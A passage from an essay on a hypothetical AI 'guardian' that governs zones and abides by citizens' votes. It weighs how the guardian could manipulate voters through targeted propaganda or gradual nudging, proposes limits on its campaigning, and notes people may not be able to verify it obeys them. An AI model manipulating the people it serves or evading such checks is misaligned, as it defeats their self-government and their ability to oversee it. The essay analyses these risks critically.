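A vote also means little if the guardian can decide how people will vote. Ramsahoye warns that advanced AI could aim propaganda at each person's weaknesses, or nudge people so gradually that they feel they chose the result themselves. If an amendment needs 60 percent and 61 percent of voters support it, the guardian can defeat it by changing the minds of only just over 1 percent of voters.

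Even honest information can change many people's opinions. Stanger reports that in Taiwan's assembly, support for forcing platforms to be open about their algorithms fell by 27.5 points after people considered the drawbacks. Good deliberation should change minds when there are good reasons. But people who saw a different list of drawbacks might have reached a different conclusion. Tang says AI tools also helped run the discussions and combined the ideas into proposals.

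The framework could limit how the guardian takes part in a vote. It might allow the guardian one public statement, the same for everyone, and give its critics equal space. It might also forbid the guardian from discussing the vote with anyone in private. The statement could be withheld from a random tenth of voters, so that people could compare their votes with everyone else's and see how much it had mattered.

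These limits would catch a guardian that argued too hard, but not one that influenced people in other ways. The guardian would write the lessons that teach every child about the zones, choose which new zones to open and perhaps pay everyone's income. The tenth of voters who never saw its statement would still have grown up under this influence. People might also be unable to tell whether it was obeying the limits, and they might want it to say more than the limits allow. If it knew that a looser computing limit would probably kill thousands of people, most of us would want it to warn us as forcefully as it could.

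But manipulation is a danger whether residents vote or move, so it is no reason to prefer moving. A guardian that could talk people out of an amendment could also talk them into joining a zone, or into staying in one that treated them badly. People who rely on free movement already trust the guardian to describe the zones honestly and keep the borders open. Trusting it to obey their votes would take more trust, because it might well think an amendment disastrous but would rarely think so of an open border.
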